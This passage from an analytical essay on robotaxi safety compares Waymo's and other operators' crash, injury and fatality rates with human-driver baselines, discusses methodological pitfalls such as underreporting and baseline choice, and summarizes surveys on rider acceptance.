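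Chen and Shladover, at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated crash rates from reports that companies filed with state regulators. Uber reported 2,158 crashes over 139 million miles of trips in San Francisco in 2020, or 15.5 per million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had 14 crashes in just under a million miles there between September 2022 and August 2023, or 14.1 per million.

Most of the gap between Michigan's 64.9 and Uber's 15.5 probably comes from what counts as a crash. The Michigan figure includes very light contacts that the equipment detected. Uber's figure includes crashes that somebody reported to the company, and in all but five of the 2,158 someone alleged damage or injury. If a driver tapped a bumper at a red light and drove on, the contact would count in Michigan's study but usually not in Uber's. When Cruise counted only impacts of roughly 5 mph or more, its ride-hail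 rate fell to 11.8, below Uber's.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) gives more rates for the same city. Waymo employees wrote the paper, but the rates for all drivers come from public records for 2022. The table counts vehicles in crashes per million miles.

| San Francisco drivers | What counts as a crash | Rate |
|---|---|---|
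| Ride-hail, 2016–2018 | Any contact, including an estimate of missed ones | 64.9 |
| Uber, 2020 | Reported to Uber | 15.5 |
| Ride-hail, 2016–2018 | Impacts of about 5 mph or more | 11.8 |
| All drivers, 2022 | Any damage or injury, including an estimate of unreported crashes | 10.5 |
| All drivers, 2022 | Reported to police | 5.9 |
| All drivers, 2022 | Injury, including an estimate of unreported crashes | 5.8 |
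| All drivers, 2022 | Injury reported to police | 4.0 |

A company could get almost any result by choosing its baseline from this list. Cruise used the Michigan study to support its claim of 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles. Chen and Shladover counted 44 crashes in about 727,000 driverless Cruise miles, or roughly 61 per million. That rate is slightly lower than the Michigan study's rate for ride-hail drivers and about four times the rate for Uber drivers.

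Cruise also claimed 94% fewer collisions in which its car was the main contributor. For the human baseline, it assumed that ride-hail drivers were mainly responsible for half of their crashes. In the Uber reports, the Uber driver was mainly responsible for 23% of crashes and the other party for 55%, with the rest undetermined. Uber has an incentive to blame the other party, but even if its drivers caused every undetermined crash, their share would be 45%, still below the half that Cruise assumed. Cruise's assumption therefore probably made human drivers look worse than they were.

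The near tie between Waymo and Uber means little. With only 14 crashes, Waymo's true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 8 to 24 crashes per million miles. Waymo also had to report minor damage that an Uber driver might not have reported, which suggests that the comparison was biased against Waymo. Chen and Shladover thought that Waymo's greater share of night driving gave it an advantage, because the streets were emptier. But researchers whom Waymo cites found that crash rates are generally higher late at night, so it isn't clear whether night driving helped or hurt Waymo in the comparison.

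The data have not improved since. Lyft's filing for 2020 was only about 30% complete, and both companies redacted much of their 2021 data. Waymo says that a comparison with taxis or ride-hailing could be informative, but that no public source gives both crashes and mileage for these drivers across a wide range of outcomes. Waymo's claim isn't enough on its own, because the company benefits from the usual comparison, but Chen and Shladover had the same problem and asked regulators to lift the redactions.

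### Are hired drivers better or worse than average?

The Open Plans report estimated that New York's for-hire drivers were 14 times safer than the city's average driver, and that Waymo's national rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was one and a half times the for-hire drivers' rate. If hired drivers were really that good, premise 2 would make robotaxis harder to justify.

The researchers have since retracted the safety analysis, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions for serious for-hire crashes, according to an editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). City Journal had already described what looks like the same problem. For the city as a whole, the analysis used a broad category of serious injury that includes concussions and fractures, but for hired drivers it used a city category limited to injuries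 that threaten life or are likely to cause long-term disability.

The mismatch shows up in the ratio of serious to fatal crashes. Citywide, the report had 3,188 crashes with a death or serious injury and 252 with a death, or about 13 to 1. For hired drivers it had 16 and 15. Taken literally, those figures mean that New York's taxi drivers almost never seriously injure anyone without killing somebody. City Journal applied the citywide ratio to the hired drivers and got about 190 serious crashes instead of 16, which would make Waymo's rate about one eighth of theirs. That is a guess that assumes the same ratio holds for hired drivers, but it shows that the definition of a serious crash can reverse the result.

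City Journal reports that, for injuries of any severity, the same analysis found slightly higher crash rates among Uber and Lyft drivers than among other New Yorkers, and still higher rates among yellow cab drivers. The retraction makes these figures hard to rely on too, but they are consistent with Chen and Shladover's view that ride-hail drivers are a higher-risk group because they tend to be younger, are more often men, and work longer hours.

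There are also reasons to expect hired drivers to be safer. New York's taxi regulator requires a background check, a safe driving record and 24 hours of training (NYC TLC, 2026). Professional drivers know their streets, and they risk losing their income if they drive drunk. But the rules differ between cities, so there may be no single baseline for hired drivers.

The revised page for Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* calls Waymo's early record encouraging but still describes for-hire drivers as safer than everyday ones. It recommends that robotaxi companies compare themselves with for-hire drivers before they can get a license. This recommendation is sensible, but the city would first have to publish for-hire crash data that use the same definitions as other crash data.

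### Making the comparison fair

Whichever drivers a researcher picks, the human and robotaxi figures have to measure the same thing. The usual sources don't.

Since 2021, the federal Standing General Order (SGO) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and until mid-2025 this included even very minor contacts. Human drivers often don't report their crashes. Kusano and colleagues use a federal estimate that police receive no report of 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries. If so, police miss about 47 injury crashes for every 100 they record. Correcting for this raises the human injury rate in San Francisco from 4.0 to 5.8.

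The correction can change the result of a close comparison. A robotaxi with an injury rate of 4.0 would be no better than San Francisco's drivers before the correction but about 31% better after it. The correction is also rough, because Waymo applies one national percentage to every city. In Kusano and colleagues' figures, injury crashes make up 68% of police-reported crashes in San Francisco but only 29% in Phoenix. This gap seems more likely to come from San Francisco police recording fewer minor crashes than from crashes there being so much more harmful. If so, reporting habits differ too much for one percentage to fit both cities.

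Another solution is to discard the robotaxi crashes that a person wouldn't have reported. In *Rise of the machines*, the research paper behind the IIHS comparison, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each crash and judged whether "a reasonable person" would have reported it, disregarding the cost of damaged sensors and the company's prominence. They judged that only 22% of the crashes would or might have been reported. This method doesn't use the national percentage, but it depends on the readers' judgment and on descriptions written by the companies.

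Robotaxis should also be compared with humans who drive in the same places. Even the all-driver baseline varies widely by city. Waymo's hub lists a human injury rate of 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. On freeways, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues found a human injury rate nearly 3.5 times as high in Atlanta as in Phoenix.

Crash rates vary within a city, which can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8, so a robotaxi fleet with a rate of 4.0 looks 43% worse. But if the fleet does four fifths of its driving downtown, human drivers with the same mix of streets would have a rate of 5.2, and the fleet's rate is 23% lower than that.

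Waymo makes this kind of adjustment by weighting the human crash rate in each part of a city according to how much its cars drive there. It also leaves freeways out of both the Waymo and the human figures. This partly answers an objection from Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's center for transportation technology. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Liu said it wasn't fair to compare Waymo's driving, which is mostly on slow streets, with human driving in general. The objection still applies to anyone who uses Waymo's results to predict how its cars will do on faster roads. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

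A third mistake is to compare a crash rate for humans with a crashed-vehicle rate for robotaxis, which counts each vehicle involved. In Waymo's example, two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. They have had one crash in 200 miles, so their crash rate is 0.5 per 100 miles. But two vehicles crashed, so their crashed-vehicle rate is 1 per 100 miles. If a robotaxi drives 100 miles and hits a car from outside its fleet, the company records one crash in 100 miles, which is also a rate of 1. The robotaxi has done as well as the human drivers, but comparing its 1 with their 0.5 makes it seem to crash twice as often.

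The error is easy to make because official summaries usually give the number of crashes rather than the number of vehicles that crashed. In 2022, the United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would look nearly 80% worse if a journalist compared it with the lower number.

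Replacing a hired driver also complicates the comparison, because the driver can get hurt too. Koopman pointed out to Zipper that a regular taxi carries one person half the time and two the other half, while a robotaxi is empty half the time and carries one person the other half. The robotaxi has a third as many people inside on average, so he would expect about a third as much harm to occupants even if it drove no better.

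*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates how much of driverless cars' lower injury rate comes from their empty seats. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with someone inside, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its advantage in airbag crashes is about as large as in injury crashes. That is a good reason to think the ADS does drive better. Having no driver to injure is also a real safety benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving.

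Some biases count against the robotaxi. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Fleet operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if a person could still drive it. A study that treats every tow as a sign of a serious crash will therefore overstate the severity of robotaxi crashes.

### Is the average driver a fair standard?

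The average crash rate for human drivers combines mostly sober people with a few very dangerous ones. Suppose drunk drivers cover 2% of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as sober drivers. If sober drivers have one crash per million miles, the average for all drivers is 1.18. A robotaxi that beats this average by 10% would have 1.06 crashes per million miles. The company could truthfully advertise that it is safer than human drivers, even though its passengers would be slightly safer with a sober driver.

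That seems too low a standard for a paid service. Nobody would accept a taxi company whose drivers were drunk for 2% of their miles, even if that matched the city's traffic as a whole. Passengers can reasonably expect a sober, attentive driver, and regulators like New York's try to ensure they get one. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* goes further and presents public transit as the safer alternative. That is a strong argument about where a city should spend its money, but it doesn't help a passenger choose between a robotaxi and an Uber at two in the morning.

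The best argument for comparing robotaxis with the average driver is that drunk and tired people do drive, and replacing some of their driving prevents injuries. Waymo cites modeling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which introducing automated cars only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. If regulators had required robotaxis to match a perfect chauffeur, ordinary drivers would have killed people in the meantime. Hired drivers get tired too, and a passenger can't tell from the app which ones have been working for twelve hours.

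But this argument depends on whose driving the robotaxi replaces. A robotaxi ride that replaces a drunk person's drive home prevents a lot of risk, but an Uber would have prevented most of it too. For a customer who would otherwise take an Uber, the city's drunk drivers are irrelevant to the choice. The average human driver is therefore a better standard for personal automated cars, which would replace a wide range of drivers, than for robotaxis. This is a difficulty for premise 2, because people who stress that robotaxis replace hired drivers often then compare them with all drivers.

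The choice of standard matters less when a robotaxi fleet crashes far less often than the average driver. Waymo reports more than 80% fewer injury crashes than local drivers. In the example above, a fleet that far below the average would easily beat the sober drivers too, but a newcomer that only matched the average would not. Before each software release, Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It doesn't treat a low crash rate as proof.

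An average also lets good driving in one place offset a blunder in another. Liu told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which automated cars crash or disengage are routine for humans. A robotaxi might avoid hundreds of collisions at intersections through quick reactions, then drive into floodwater that any attentive person would have avoided, and still have an excellent crash rate. Under the "careful and competent" standard, it would be judged on driving into the flood, much as a court would hold a human chauffeur responsible for running a red light despite a clean record. But applied strictly to every incident, that standard could keep a car off the road even if it would have prevented far more injuries than it caused.

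## What the crash records show

Waymo's robotaxis have far fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers do. Waymo's own data, an independent study and insurance claims all support this, making it the best-documented part of the case for robotaxis. But the evidence covers only one company on slower roads, and there isn't yet enough of it to tell whether Waymo's cars also kill fewer people.

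### Waymo's own figures

Waymo (2026) published its latest results on September 24, covering 271.3 million rider-only miles through the end of June. Human drivers in the same areas are in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so over that distance they would have been in about 1,023. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 per million, or about 182, which is 82% fewer. Both rates include every crash in which anyone was hurt, no matter who caused it.

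With this many crashes, chance has little effect on the estimate, and the true reduction is very probably between 79% and 85%. The correction for injuries that human drivers never reported has a larger effect, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%.

For crashes with a serious injury or a death, Waymo reports a reduction of 95%, or 55 fewer crashes. That means human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes and Waymo had three. Three is a small count, and an equally safe fleet with worse luck might have had eight or nine, but even nine would be a reduction of about 85%. An airbag either goes off or it doesn't, so counting airbag deployments is another check that leaves less room for disagreement about what counts. The airbags in Waymo's cars deployed in 0.05 crashes per million miles, compared with 1.06 for human drivers' cars.

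The table shows Waymo's injury results by city next to the results of the IIHS study, which covers an earlier period and also includes crashes without injuries.

| City | Waymo's miles through June 2026 | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction | IIHS result for police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% | 76% lower |
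| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% | 71% lower |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% | 4% higher |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% | Not studied |

Waymo's injury rate doesn't vary much between cities, but the human rate varies more than threefold, so Waymo's percentage reduction depends heavily on how dangerous the local traffic is.

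### The IIHS study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger started with 1,692 federal crash records from Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies, covering July 2021 through December 2024, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded those that happened on private property, those in which a person was driving, and those that weren't really crashes, which left 736.

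All three researchers read each report, and at least two had to agree on whether an ordinary driver would have told the police about the crash. They judged that a driver would or might have done so in only 159 crashes. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of these, and the car was driverless in 64.

Waymo had 64 police-reportable crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles in that period, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 900,509 police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, though 64 crashes is a fairly small sample, and the true reduction could plausibly have been anywhere from 60% to 76%. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

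The Austin result means very little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the study's average human rate, human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would have changed the result completely. Waymo's later record in Austin, over 21 million miles, is one of its best.

San Francisco is harder to explain. One reason may be that California's crash database does not have to include police-reported crashes in which nobody was hurt (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025, *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*). Missing crashes make human drivers look safer than they are. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Los Angeles is in the same state and Waymo's rate there was 71% lower. San Francisco's police may record fewer minor crashes. IIHS also used regional mileage data, whereas Waymo weights the human rate toward the neighborhoods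 where its cars drive most. Or Waymo's cars may really have more minor collisions on San Francisco's crowded streets. There is much less doubt about injuries, where the human rate is ten times Waymo's.

IIHS judged the crashes itself, but it had to use Waymo's mileage and the companies' descriptions. Those descriptions may be misleading. In 26 crashes that Jang examined, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but an AI model that read only the companies' descriptions recognized this in seven. People may well read more critically than the model did. And even if the descriptions had led the IIHS researchers to miss half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes, the true count would be 128 and Waymo's rate would still be 37% lower than the human rate.

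### Which crashes Waymo avoids

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, divides crashes into 11 types and covers 56.7 million miles through January 2025. The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles than the human benchmark (confidence interval 87% to 99%). The researchers also found clear reductions in injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and no crash type in which Waymo was clearly worse. They could not yet show a clear reduction in rear-end injury crashes.

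Waymo has since driven almost five times as far, and its current figures fill that gap.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideswipe and other lateral | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
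| Secondary (the car was not in the first impact) | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Nearly half of the 841 avoided crashes would have happened at intersections. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of the crashes Waymo still has, and in most of them another driver probably ran into the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

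In the IIHS data, other drivers run into Waymos less often than into ordinary cars. This is evidence against some people's suspicion that robotaxis get hit because they brake abruptly. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by the other driver. In one, a driver lost control of a pickup truck, which broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

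Insurance claims are useful here because somebody outside the company has to make them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that the Swiss Re study described earlier found nine property damage claims and two injury claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles. The rate of property claims was 88% below that of human drivers in the same areas. The 92% reduction in injury claims is imprecise because it rests on only two claims. If a fleet like Waymo's would typically have seven, the reduction would be around 70%. The property figure rests on more claims, and it also suggests that Waymo causes less damage, not just that its cars carry fewer people who could be hurt. Waymo collaborated on the Swiss Re study too, so it is not fully independent.

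### Does Waymo also have fewer fatal crashes?

Nobody can tell yet from the number of deaths whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers, because fatal crashes are so rare that 271 million miles of driving is too little for a comparison.

Official statistics usually count deaths, but a comparison with Waymo's figures requires counting crashed vehicles, as Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues do. In the areas they studied, 5 to 14 vehicles were in fatal crashes per billion miles driven on freeways. The rates on surface streets (all roads other than freeways) were 1.2 to 5.3 times as high, depending on the city. Multiplying the two lowest numbers and the two highest gives a range of 6 to 74 vehicles per billion miles on surface streets. At those rates, human drivers would have been in 1.6 to 20 fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven.

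That range is too wide to be very useful, but national data can narrow it. American surface streets have 16 deaths per billion miles. The number of vehicles in fatal crashes should be somewhat higher, because many of those crashes involve more than one vehicle, so 20 per billion miles is a reasonable guess. At that rate, human drivers would have been in 5.4 fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. The right number may be lower, because the smaller roads that officials classify as local have only about 9 deaths per billion miles.

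Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately. Its serious-injury category includes deaths, so at most three of those crashes were fatal. The real total could be higher, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category when it can't get the police report. The next table shows what each possible count would mean if 5.4 is the right number for human drivers.

| Fatal crashes involving Waymo | Plausible range for Waymo's rate, compared with the human rate |
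|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 68% |
| 1 | Under 1% to 103% |
| 2 | 4% to 133% |
| 3 | 11% to 162% |

If all three crashes were fatal, Waymo's cars might have anywhere from 89% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to 62% more. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about one time in five.

Waymo says it hasn't published a separate comparison because it has too few miles. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues calculated that an operator would have to drive 0.7 to 1.9 billion freeway miles to confirm a 75% reduction in fatal crashes. The distance falls as the human rate rises, so at 20 fatal crashes per billion miles it would be about 500 million miles. Waymo drove 50.7 million miles in the second quarter of 2026 and could reach that distance by late 2027. If the true reduction were only 25%, it would need about 6 billion miles.

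Until then, the injury record is the best guide, but it may be misleading because fatal crashes are often of a different type from minor ones. On freeways, rear-end collisions make up about half of police-reported crashes but less than a quarter of fatal ones. Pedestrians are involved in 1% or less of police-reported freeway crashes but 9% to 21% of fatal ones. A car could therefore be excellent at avoiding rear-end collisions and still be bad at avoiding pedestrians.

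This is less of a worry on city streets because Waymo's crash reductions are largest in some of the more dangerous types, including single-vehicle and pedestrian crashes. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. The ADS avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is Waymo's own simulation, and the ADS doesn't drink or speed, so the first result isn't very surprising. The second is more impressive because the driver who started the crash still made the original mistake.

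Zipper argued in January 2026 that we still didn't know whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. The IIHS study has since largely answered that question in Waymo's favor for injuries on city streets. Waymo probably has fewer fatal crashes too, but that is a prediction from other evidence, and Zipper is still right that nobody has shown it.

### Mileage, software and harm without a crash

Waymo supplies the mileage in all of these studies, and an outsider can't easily check it. But only a very large error would change the main result. Waymo's cars had 182 injury crashes in a reported 271 million miles, and human drivers would have that many in about 48 million. Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold to be no better than human drivers.

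A more realistic problem is that the software keeps changing. Waymo adds together the miles from all its releases, and more than a third of the total comes from the first half of 2026. Suppose a bad update doubled the injury rate for a month. Waymo drives about 17 million miles in a month, so its injury crashes that month would rise from about 11 to 22. Its overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to 81%, a change hardly anyone would notice.

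Waymo tests each release before using it and says that splitting the record into shorter periods would make the results less certain. Both points are fair, but as a result the public record is more useful for judging Waymo's past than for catching a new fault. Teoh and colleagues add that researchers can't keep reading every crash report by hand as fleets grow. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the current system of data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

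Crash rates also leave out harm that doesn't involve a collision. Streetsblog lists Waymos that have parked in bike lanes, passed school buses and blocked emergency vehicles. A Waymo could delay an ambulance long enough for a patient to die without adding to the company's crash rate. Waymo's comparison includes a crash if another car hits a stopped Waymo, but not if a cyclist swerves around the Waymo and hits something else, because nothing touched its car. Waymo excludes such crashes to match police data, which also leave out untouched vehicles. That makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out a kind of harm that might be more common with robotaxis.

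Crash records omit near misses for the same reason. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Waymo's cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. An incident like that can reveal a dangerous fault even when the car hits nothing. A regulator relying on injury figures would not see such a fault until someone was hurt.

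It is hard to say how much these omissions matter, because nobody publishes comparable rates for human drivers, who also block ambulances and drive into closed lanes. The omissions probably don't outweigh 841 fewer injury crashes, but they are a good reason not to treat the crash rate as a complete measure of safety.

### Will the record hold in a new place?

Insurers have to answer this question when a robotaxi company enters Miami, because they must price its coverage before the cars have driven there.

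Jang's pricing paper adapts a standard insurance method. An insurer with little experience of a city blends that city's record with records from elsewhere, and gives the local record more weight as it grows. Jang also gives more weight to records from similar cities, using a machine-learning model to measure similarity from road layouts, population, land use and human crash history. By this measure, Boston most resembles San Francisco, and Denver resembles Austin and Phoenix.

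Jang tested the method on 648 crashes that Waymo reported in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. Many were minor, so the rates are much higher than the injury rates above. The table gives Jang's predictions for three cities before any local driving.

| City | Plausible range, crashes per million miles | Highest figure divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Denver | 0.20 to 3.9 | 19 |
| Boston | 0.14 to 8.3 | 58 |
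| Miami | 0.05 to 11.3 | 252 |

The range for Miami is almost useless for setting a price. Three crashes in the first million miles there would triple Jang's central estimate. Jang also calculates that it would take about twelve cities, rather than four, to show reliably that comparing similar cities improves the predictions.

These numbers probably exaggerate the differences between cities. Jang didn't have Waymo's mileage for each city during the study period, so he or she divided the total according to how far Waymo had driven in each city since it began. This gives too few miles to cities where Waymo was growing quickly. Jang's estimate for Austin is 7.3 million miles over the whole period, but Waymo's figures imply that it drove about 10 million there in the first half of 2026 alone. Austin's rate of 10.2 crashes per million miles, the highest of the four, is probably much too high.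 The central predictions for the three new cities also look too low, since they are all around one crash per million miles and the lowest rate in the existing cities was 2.9, in Phoenix.

Waymo's results in newer cities are more encouraging. Waymo (2026) first included Atlanta in its analysis in June. By the end of that month, its cars had driven 8.6 million miles there and had about seven injury crashes, compared with about 56 expected from human drivers. Waymo also reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but this is weak evidence because only about two were expected from human drivers.

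Waymo's results in Atlanta and Austin show that its crash record can carry over to another warm city with similar kinds of streets. They don't show much about how its cars would do in snow, because the cities in the data get hardly any. Public rides in Denver began only in September, after the data end.

Freeways are an even bigger change, with no intersections and very few people on foot. Nearly half of Waymo's avoided injury crashes are at intersections, and another sixth involve pedestrians or cyclists, so most of its advantage comes from crashes that seldom or never happen on freeways. Human drivers also do better there. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues found that their injury rate on surface streets was 1.7 to 2.8 times their freeway rate. Waymo therefore has to beat a lower human crash rate on roads with fewer of the crashes it usually avoids. It may still succeed, because the ADS doesn't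 get drunk or fall asleep. But its surface-street record can't show that it will, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to report separately.

This weakens premise 5 a little. Slow expansion produces evidence, but that evidence helps most when the next step resembles the last one. If a company expands from Phoenix to Atlanta, most of its crash record still applies, but if it adds freeways or snow, it has to collect much of the evidence again.

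### Other companies' robotaxis

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage. Without mileage, a crash count is almost useless for judging safety. IIHS counted 10 police-reportable crashes involving Zoox. Zoox's crash rate would match the human average if its cars had driven 2.5 million miles, but would be about 75% lower if they had driven 10 million. Some of the 10 crashes may also have happened with a safety driver in the car, as 25 of Waymo's 89 crashes did.

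The IIHS study doesn't cover Tesla's robotaxi service, which began after the study period ended. Tesla has given a rough total of nearly 2 million unsupervised miles, but researchers also need to know where and when the cars drove them. Even with those details, the record would be short. Over 2 million miles, the average human rate Waymo uses for comparison would produce seven or eight injury crashes, and Waymo's own rate would produce one or two. If Tesla had four, researchers couldn't tell which of the two rates its cars matched. Tesla's much larger mileage with human supervision doesn't show how the cars would perform alone, because the supervisors prevent some crashes.

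For Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide in China, even the crash counts are missing from these studies, since American reporting rules don't apply there.

Because mileage data are missing, Jang's other paper compares the kinds of crashes robotaxis have, not how many. It covers every company that reports to the federal government. Single-vehicle crashes, and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, make up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car was usually the one hit, even when Jang left out the company with the most crashes. This is mildly good news about the other companies, but a fleet could have the same mix of crashes as Waymo and ten times as many of them.

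Jang also found that a study of robotaxis can easily end up covering almost only Waymo. In its federal reports, Waymo describes its driverless cars as having no operator, while Cruise described its own as having a remote operator. A researcher who selected only the crashes listed with no operator would get 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's.

In Chen and Shladover's San Francisco data, which include mileage for both companies, Cruise's driverless cars crashed more than four times as often as Waymo's. Both companies ran managed fleets within set boundaries. Those conditions may make safe driving easier to achieve, but they don't guarantee it.

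Waymo's robotaxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where they have driven most. This shows that safer-than-human driving is achievable, which matters for the argument that taxis are a sensible place to start. But the evidence is too narrow to show that robotaxis in general are safer than human drivers. A city deciding whether to admit Tesla or Zoox can't assume that Waymo's 82% applies to them, and should ask each company for its own crash and mileage data.

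## Whether riders' tolerance of human drivers extends to machines

A robotaxi service needs passengers as well as a good crash record. Premise 3, that riders already tolerate a hired driver's errors, helps robotaxis only if riders will also tolerate a machine's. In experiments and polls, most people want a machine to be safer than a human driver before they will ride with it. Actual behavior is more encouraging, as about half of Uber's customers accepted driverless rides when offered them.

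### What it means to tolerate a driver

A passenger may tolerate a driver by not thinking about the danger, as most people probably do when they order an Uber. Another may know the risk and accept it because the trip is worth it. Tolerance can also mean forgiveness, as when a passenger orders another ride the day after a driver ran a red light.

Passengers probably tolerate taxi drivers day to day mostly because they pay little attention to the driving. The driving is harder to ignore in a new machine, because a steering wheel that turns by itself makes passengers think about who is driving. They may stop noticing with time, as people did with elevators without operators.

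Riders may not forgive a robotaxi for mistakes they accept from human drivers. Michigan Public's *Why does it feel so weird to ride in a driverless car?*, a story by the US broadcaster NPR, describes a San Francisco music teacher, Dan Avedikian, whose robotaxi signaled a left turn and then didn't make it. Avedikian said human drivers do this constantly, himself included, but he hadn't expected it from a robotaxi, "because the robot should be perfect, right?"

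Some of this strictness is reasonable. A passenger whose Uber driver runs a red light will probably never meet that driver again, but if a Waymo runs one, the next Waymo will have much the same software, so the mistake is better evidence of how the next ride will go.

### Giving up the wheel

A taxi passenger already lets a stranger steer and brake. If an ADS replaces the stranger, the passenger loses someone to talk to and to ask to slow down, but doesn't give up control of the car, as a driver does when switching on an ADS in their own car.

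This ought to make robotaxis easier to accept, and the University of Southern California's LABarometer survey (2026) of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents gives some support. Asked how safe they felt from accidents, 27% rated private vehicles "safe" or "very safe", compared with 12% for ride-hailing services such as Uber and Lyft and 9% for robotaxis such as Waymo. The 15-point gap between private vehicles and ride-hailing was much larger than the 3-point gap between ride-hailing and robotaxis, which was not statistically significant.

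Most Americans still prefer a human driver. When YouGov asked 1,002 US adults in August 2025 which taxi they would take if cost and convenience were equal, 78% chose one with a human driver and 9% chose a driverless one. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a poll from May, 72% thought a car they drove themselves was safer to ride in than a driverless car, and nearly as many, 65%, thought the same of a car driven by "an average person".

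Being used to not driving may also matter less than it seems. *Autonomous vehicles* (2025), by the market-research firm GWI, reports that 34% of ride-hailing users and 33% of public transportation users were open to automated cars, and suggests that these people are used to not being in control. But 44% of electric car owners were open to them, and they are used to driving. A liking for new technology could explain the openness of all three groups.

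People's desire for control can also count against robotaxis. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* describes a survey of 8,567 US adults in which 74% wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong. A carmaker can offer that by keeping the steering wheel, but a robotaxi company doesn't let passengers drive.

### Three experiments on how safe is safe enough

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran the closest test of premise 3 in *How safe is safe enough?* They conducted three studies with 4,566 people in total and registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. They examined two biases. Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to reject a level of performance from a machine that they would accept from a human. The better-than-average effect is most people's tendency to rate their own skills, such as driving, above average.

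In each study, the researchers randomly assigned people to answer questions about riding either in a self-driving car or with a human driver. Study 1 described both as Uber or Lyft rides. People asked about human drivers imagined that the companies calculated a safety level for every driver, then gave the lowest level they would accept. Everyone also rated their own driving.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
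|---|---|---|---|
| People analyzed | 1,745 | 896 | 1,925 |
| Measure of safety | Percentage of the average driver's accidents avoided | Percentage of US drivers who are less safe | Same as Study 2 |
| Typical rating of own driving | 66% of accidents avoided | Safer than 76% of drivers | Safer than 73% of drivers |
| Human compared with machine | More people accepted the human at the 75% and 90% levels | More people accepted the human at the 50%, 75% and 90% levels | Average requirement was the 68th percentile for a human and the 79th for a machine |

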